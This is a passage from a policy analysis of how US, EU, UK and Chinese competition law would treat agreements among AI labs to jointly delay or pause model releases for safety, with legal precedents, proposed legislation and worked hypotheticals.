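Of the options that don't need new legislation, only the supervised agreement gives much protection from private suits. It depends heavily on officials, so an administration that opposed a slowdown could refuse to sponsor an agreement. A lab in a dispute with the government might also hesitate to join one, since officials could decline to renew it.

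Joint-venture filings are the least political option because companies qualify by meeting published conditions. Felstead suggests that Congress extend the joint-venture law to cover limits on output when those limits demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. This would restrain the labs more than the July bill, which has secret notices and no time limit. It would protect them less, because the joint-venture law reduces damages but doesn't remove them.

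The labs could combine several of these options. Guidance could reassure their lawyers about shared tests within weeks, while Congress decided whether to give delays and pauses more protection.

### The debate over an exemption

Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, argue in the Just Security article that guidance would not be enough. Their best example involves a 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Suppose several labs would accept 90 days, but each fears losing customers if its rivals release after 30. They could all agree to 90 days, but subscribers could call that agreement an output restriction.

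Schnabel and Crane make a similar argument about distillation. A lab can slow Chinese developers by releasing a model only to trusted partners at first. But if another American lab sells a comparable model to the public, Chinese developers can distill that one instead. The precaution therefore works only if labs with similar models take it together.

Both examples are strong because no lab could achieve the benefit alone, but they are weaker arguments for an exemption because the government wants both results. If Congress required a 90-day review, for instance, the labs wouldn't need an agreement with each other. An exemption has a clearer advantage if Congress can't pass such a law or if legislators didn't foresee a danger.

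Hanley and Rao call the labs' request a ruse. Supporters of the July bill can reply that it requires labs to prove their purpose, and that its sponsors introduced it two months before Amodei asked for a waiver. But the bill would permit a coordinated slowdown, so its supporters can't answer the critics just by calling it narrow.

Google supports the bill and would benefit from it. Gail Slater, who opposed the HPE settlement as head of the Antitrust Division and now works with the think tank American Compass, called the exemption "well crafted" to limit the risk to competition. Her view counts for more than Google's because she sells no AI models. However, her comment was about sharing information and coordinating defenses, not slowing down.

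In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would help. The Chamber chose the experts and did not say who gave which answer, so the results are only a rough guide to expert opinion. Several of the experts' arguments are still good.

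One expert pointed to a long history of companies using safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Another thought that Congress might write rules that soon became outdated, whereas agencies could easily amend or withdraw guidance. This expert also considered guidance less exposed to politics than legislation, "even now, arguably". That is doubtful after the HPE settlement and the reversal of the IEEE letter, because officials who can easily update guidance can also easily change it for political reasons. A third expert thought business review letters would suit the problem but lacked confidence in the current agencies.

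One expert preferred binding regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Under such rules, each lab would have to meet safety requirements before release, and officials would not have to judge whether competitors had good motives for cooperating. But the rules would have to keep up with technology that changes every few months.

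The panel's preference for guidance makes sense for more limited forms of cooperation. Guidance wouldn't protect labs that agreed to pause, because courts would still follow *National Society of Professional Engineers*. One of the experts noted that the decision arguably rules out offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefits. Without any exemption, labs could therefore pause only by each deciding alone or because the government requires it. Rejecting every exemption is reasonable if the government can act in time.

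### An honest 60-day delay

Suppose three labs each finish a model and find in testing that it could guide an amateur through a difficult step in making a pathogen. The labs agree to delay release for 60 days while they build a shared filter.

Because the danger is one of the six risks, the labs send the Justice Department a notice with the test results, the model names and the end date. They would be wise to send it before discussing dates in detail, because a plaintiff could argue that an informal delay had already begun. Each lab would also keep its rivals' test results away from the employees who plan products.

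Subscribers might still sue. If 10 million people each pay $20 a month, and the delay makes two months of service worth 5% less, they lose $20 million, which becomes $60 million in trebled damages. Suppose the labs have a 20% chance of winning without the bill and a 90% chance with it. The bill would then cut their expected damages from $48 million to $6 million, not counting legal fees. These chances are illustrative, but labs might accept a defense that doesn't spare them a lawsuit if it lowers their expected damages this much.

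The labs' records would probably decide the case. A dated test report and records of daily work on the filter would support their account, while an executive's message welcoming the delay as time to catch up with a rival would hurt it. A commercial benefit would not by itself defeat the defense, because the bill concerns the labs' purpose rather than every effect of the delay. But a jury might find it hard to separate purpose from effect.

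The department could also argue that the delay increased the danger from China, since sixty days is a third to half of the four-to-six-month lead that Meserole estimated. The labs could answer that Chinese developers learn partly by distilling released models, so holding back a model slows them too. The labs would probably win both cases, but the argument about China would be much harder to answer if the delay lasted a year.

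### A delay that also blocks a smaller rival

Now suppose the three labs bring in the cloud companies that host most AI models. They all agree that for 60 days no cloud company will host any model that scores above a set level on a biology test. A startup has a model above that level but has already built and tested a good filter. The startup can't launch the model, and it loses a contract that would have earned it $30 million.

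Under current law, the startup could sue over a group boycott. A members-only safety group could look like a joint refusal to deal, which can be per se illegal, according to a discussion of Project Glasswing in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy. The argument is weak against Glasswing, where Anthropic alone decided who received its model, but much stronger here, because competitors agreed to keep the startup out.

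The July bill could make the startup's case harder. Its ban on boycotts applies only to the protection for sharing information, not to the protection for delays, although the sponsors' press release describes boycotts as prohibited. The protection for delays also covers limits on "artificial intelligence" in general, so labs could argue that it lets them restrict other companies' models as well as their own. A judge might reject that reading, because courts interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly.

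The outcome would then depend on whether the labs could prove their purpose. They would probably fail if they had refused to look at the startup's filter or had chosen the score after learning how its model performed. The startup could then recover $90 million. If the labs had applied the same rule to everyone for good reasons, they might win, and the startup would get no compensation for its loss.

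The startup might also learn of the agreement only when a cloud company turned it away, because the notice is secret. The Justice Department would know earlier and could ask a judge to intervene, but it would not have to. Officials who favored the large labs could help them by doing nothing, and the public could not check that decision against the notice.

Congress could fix most of this by protecting only the limits that participants place on their own models, setting an end date for each delay and publishing a short summary of each notice without the dangerous details. The joint-venture law already requires a public notice. Extending the ban on boycotts to delays would be simpler, but it could stop labs from jointly cutting off accounts that distill their models. To avoid that, Congress could let labs jointly refuse such customers while still forbidding them to block another American developer's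 release.

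## Would protection in the United States be enough abroad?

The July 2026 bill would change only American law. A lab that sells subscriptions in Paris or London must also obey European and British competition law, and officials there don't have to respect an exemption that Congress grants.

In 1988, the European Court of Justice ruled that a US antitrust exemption did not shield American wood pulp producers from European competition law. The European Commission, which enforces that law, had accused Finnish, Canadian and American producers of coordinating the prices they charged European customers. Some of the Americans belonged to an export association that a 1918 statute exempted from US antitrust law. The court reasoned that the producers had carried out the alleged agreement by selling in Europe, and it saw no conflict with American law, which allowed export cartels but did not require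 them. In 1993 the court threw out most of the Commission's findings of price coordination for lack of proof, but its ruling on jurisdiction stands.

In 2017 the court confirmed that EU law can also reach conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in Europe. Britain wrote a similar rule into its law in 2024. If labs agreed in San Francisco to hold back models they would have sold to Europeans, their agreement would probably meet both European tests. They would have a stronger defence if US law had ordered the pause, because they could argue that they had no choice.

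### Article 101 and its exceptions

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements between companies that may affect trade between member countries and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". That wording describes a coordinated pause more exactly than anything in the Sherman Act does.

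A restriction "by object" is one so plainly harmful that the Commission doesn't have to prove its effects. This resembles the American per se rule, except that the companies can still defend themselves. Under Article 101(3), they must prove that their agreement meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
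3. It contains no restriction that the benefit does not require.
4. It leaves real competition for a substantial part of the products.

Companies used to send their agreements to the Commission, which could grant an individual exemption. The EU abolished that system in 2004, so companies now judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies and defend that judgment if challenged. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales. For a lab with sales of $40 billion, the maximum would be $4 billion, about 44 times the treble damages in the example of the 90-day halt. National authorities and courts also apply Article 101, and European customers can sue for their actual losses, but not treble damages.

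For a time, the labs might have had a second defense, that a pause served the public. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice considered a Dutch bar association rule that forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The rule limited competition, but the court found no violation, because the bar could reasonably think the rule was necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect clients' secrets. In 2006 the court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport.

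In December 2023, in *European Superleague* and two other sports cases, the court ruled that this reasoning cannot save an agreement that restricts competition by object. Such an agreement now has to meet the four conditions. *Wouters* may still help with milder rules, such as a code of conduct for safety testers, but the labs would also have to explain why a group of companies deserves the same trust as a professional regulator.

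### Emissions and washing machines

The European Commission has treated agreements about technology that protects the public differently in two decisions. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler between 2009 and 2014. All three sold diesel cars that sprayed a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. A car with a larger tank can use more of the fluid between refills and so clean its exhaust more thoroughly.

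At regular technical meetings, the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged sensitive information about their plans. The Commission found that each company could therefore be confident that its rivals would not clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel.

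Unlike the American smog case of 1969, this one ended with a formal finding of illegality. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel only for restricting technical development, with no price-fixing or market-sharing. The Commission cut the fines by 20% because the question was new, and AI labs would be unlikely to get the same discount. But it told the companies which parts of their cooperation were lawful, including a standard filler neck for the tank, talks about the quality of the fluid and joint work on dosing software.

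The earlier decision, from January 1999, concerned CECED, a European association of appliance makers. Companies with more than 90% of the market had agreed to stop making or importing the least efficient washing machines. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition because customers lost the cheapest models, but approved it because it met the four conditions. Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months. The Commission also counted cleaner air, and estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost.

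The appliance makers set a minimum that any company could exceed, while the carmakers in effect set a maximum. A rule that no lab may release a model without a biology test resembles the appliance makers' agreement on washing machines. A cap on capability is harder to classify because it would limit technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did, but would aim to reduce danger to the public, as the appliance makers' agreement did.

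The washing-machine decision gives the labs only moderate support, because it is more than 25 years old and the appliance makers could calculate their benefits from electricity prices. The Commission has also seen companies misuse a good cause. In 2011 it fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315 million for a price cartel with Henkel that grew out of an industry project to make laundry detergent greener.

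### How a pause would fare

Tests of models already on sale might not restrict competition, in which case the labs would not need an exception. If a court did find a restriction, shared testing would have a much stronger case under the four conditions than the 90-day halt of all frontier training described earlier.

| Condition | Shared testing of public models | The 90-day halt |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Probably met, since a rival's testers find flaws that the developer missed | Possibly met, if the labs can show that the time produced better safeguards |
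| Fair share for consumers | Probably met, since customers lose little | Uncertain |
| No unnecessary restriction | Met if testers see only what they need | Probably not met, since the labs could have stopped only models that failed a test |
| Competition remains | Met | Uncertain, since the labs would still compete on price but not on new models |

The halt would probably count as a restriction by object. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered a plan by Ireland's ten main beef processors to cut their capacity by about a quarter, because the industry had too many plants. The processors said they were responding to a crisis. The court held that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also has a legitimate aim.

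On the second condition, European law offers the labs more than American law does. The Commission's current guidelines let companies count benefits to society if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the customers who bear the cost. Almost everyone who pays for a chatbot would also be at risk in a pandemic. In the example, each subscriber paid $60 over three months and lost 5% of that, or $3, in value. If people value small cuts in their risk of death at $10 million per life saved, $3 is worth a cut of about one in 3.3 million. Subscribers would benefit overall if the halt reduced each one's risk of dying by more than that.

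An American judge would probably refuse to make this calculation. A European judge could, but the labs would have to prove how much a three-month halt lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. A shorter delay after a specific failed test would be much easier to defend.

### Guidance in Brussels and London

The Commission's revised 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a soft safe harbor for sustainability standards. The standard must be voluntary and open, companies must be free to exceed it, and they may not exchange sensitive information that the standard doesn't require. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the companies' combined market share must be no more than 20%.

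Constantin describes this as the only such safe harbor for competitors' standards that the European Commission has written since 2004. That is slightly overstated, because the same guidelines also treat other standards as normally lawful if they are open, transparent and voluntary, and anyone can use them on fair terms. A shared safety benchmark could probably qualify as one of these standards, but an agreed delay could not.

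Companies with a new legal question can also ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter. The Commission widened this option in 2022 and issued the first letters under it in July 2025, one about electric equipment for ports and the other about carmakers negotiating patent licenses together. A letter doesn't bind national authorities or courts, but the Commission will not normally fine a company that relied on one in good faith. The Commission doesn't answer hypothetical questions, so the labs would need a fairly complete agreement before they asked.

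Britain's ban, in the Competition Act 1998, closely follows Article 101 and has the same four conditions for exemption. In October 2023 its regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published guidance on environmental agreements, with an open-door policy for companies that want informal advice. If companies discuss a plan with the CMA and the CMA raises no concerns, it will not fine them later. The Fairtrade Foundation was the first to use the policy. For agreements that fight climate change, the CMA goes further than the Commission by counting benefits to all British consumers.

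That approach would suit AI safety because the benefits of safety also reach people who buy nothing from the labs. But the guidance covers only environmental aims. The CMA wrote it without new legislation and could write something similar for AI, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

No lab appears to have used any of these routes for AI safety. Constantin reported on September 12, 2026 that nobody had asked Brussels for clearance, although the legal scholars Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield had examined how EU competition law applies to such cooperation as early as 2021. The labs asked only Washington for a waiver. Requesting a guidance letter on shared testing would be an easy way to find out how strict the Commission intends to be.

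The European Commission's *Newsroom* page also describes a revision of the 2004 enforcement rules, which could be a chance to add a faster form of clearance.

### European officials disagree about rivalry

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, spoke at Fordham University in New York on September 17, five days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Law360 reported that she argued competition between AI companies reduces risk and raised concerns about the need to regulate them. She said one of her main aims had been to stop large technology companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI".

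Her argument contradicts the labs' main reason for a pause, that rivalry makes them careless. Competition helps customers who can recognize a safer product and switch to it, and it prevents one company's mistake from affecting everyone. It does much less for people who never chose a chatbot but could be harmed by its misuse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had made a similar case for competition two days earlier, and his company would benefit if it kept racing while others slowed down.

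The day before, Ribera's own president, Ursula von der Leyen, had sounded much closer to Amodei. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she said in her annual address that if the people developing the technology thought it was time to slow down, "then we should be too". The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a plan to bring the main labs together and discuss how Europe can support their efforts. Von der Leyen gave no date and named no companies. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, said that relentless competition was pushing AI companies to relax their efforts to keep control of their systems, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Η ΕΕ εκφράζει ανησυχία για έναν αγώνα δρόμου στον τομέα της ΤΝ* (2026).

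The labs should not treat von der Leyen's sympathy as permission. In 2003 the Commission fined French farming and slaughterhouse federations €16.7 million for agreeing on minimum beef prices during the mad cow crisis, although France's agriculture minister had encouraged the deal. Ribera has said that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs". The US Supreme Court has similarly advised taking social goals to Congress.

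European officials have so far preferred regulation to agreements between labs. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei requested became EU law in August 2025. The AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Each lab can comply without promising its rivals anything. But if labs agreed on how far to exceed the legal minimum, their conduct would be much closer to that of the carmakers.

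Safety paperwork can also reach competition enforcers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, national authorities that supervise products under the AI Act must give competition enforcers any information that may interest them.

European rivals would probably complain about a pact. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, and others accused American labs of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance. Mistral wants time to catch up, so it should welcome a pause that bound only its American rivals. Its objection makes more sense if it expects the same limits to become law for everyone.

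### China

China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or restrict the development of new technology or products. It exempts some agreements that improve technology, set common standards or serve public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief. The companies must usually show that their agreement does not severely restrict competition and that consumers share the benefits. On paper, these exemptions give a safety pause a better chance than American law does, but much would depend on the government, whose market regulator enforces the law.

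China's antitrust law also covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in China. That matters little to OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their models there. The larger problem is that a pact among American labs would not bind Chinese developers, who could catch up during a long pause.

Bringing Chinese labs into the pact would not solve the legal problem, because American subscribers could sue them too. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing export prices, and in 2013 they won a judgment of about $147 million. The makers argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and the Chinese government supported them in court. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for Chinese law.

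A treaty would be safer, because if the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China each passed a law requiring its own labs to observe the same limit, no lab would need an agreement with a competitor. But negotiations could take years, and until then the labs would have to work within their own countries' competition laws.
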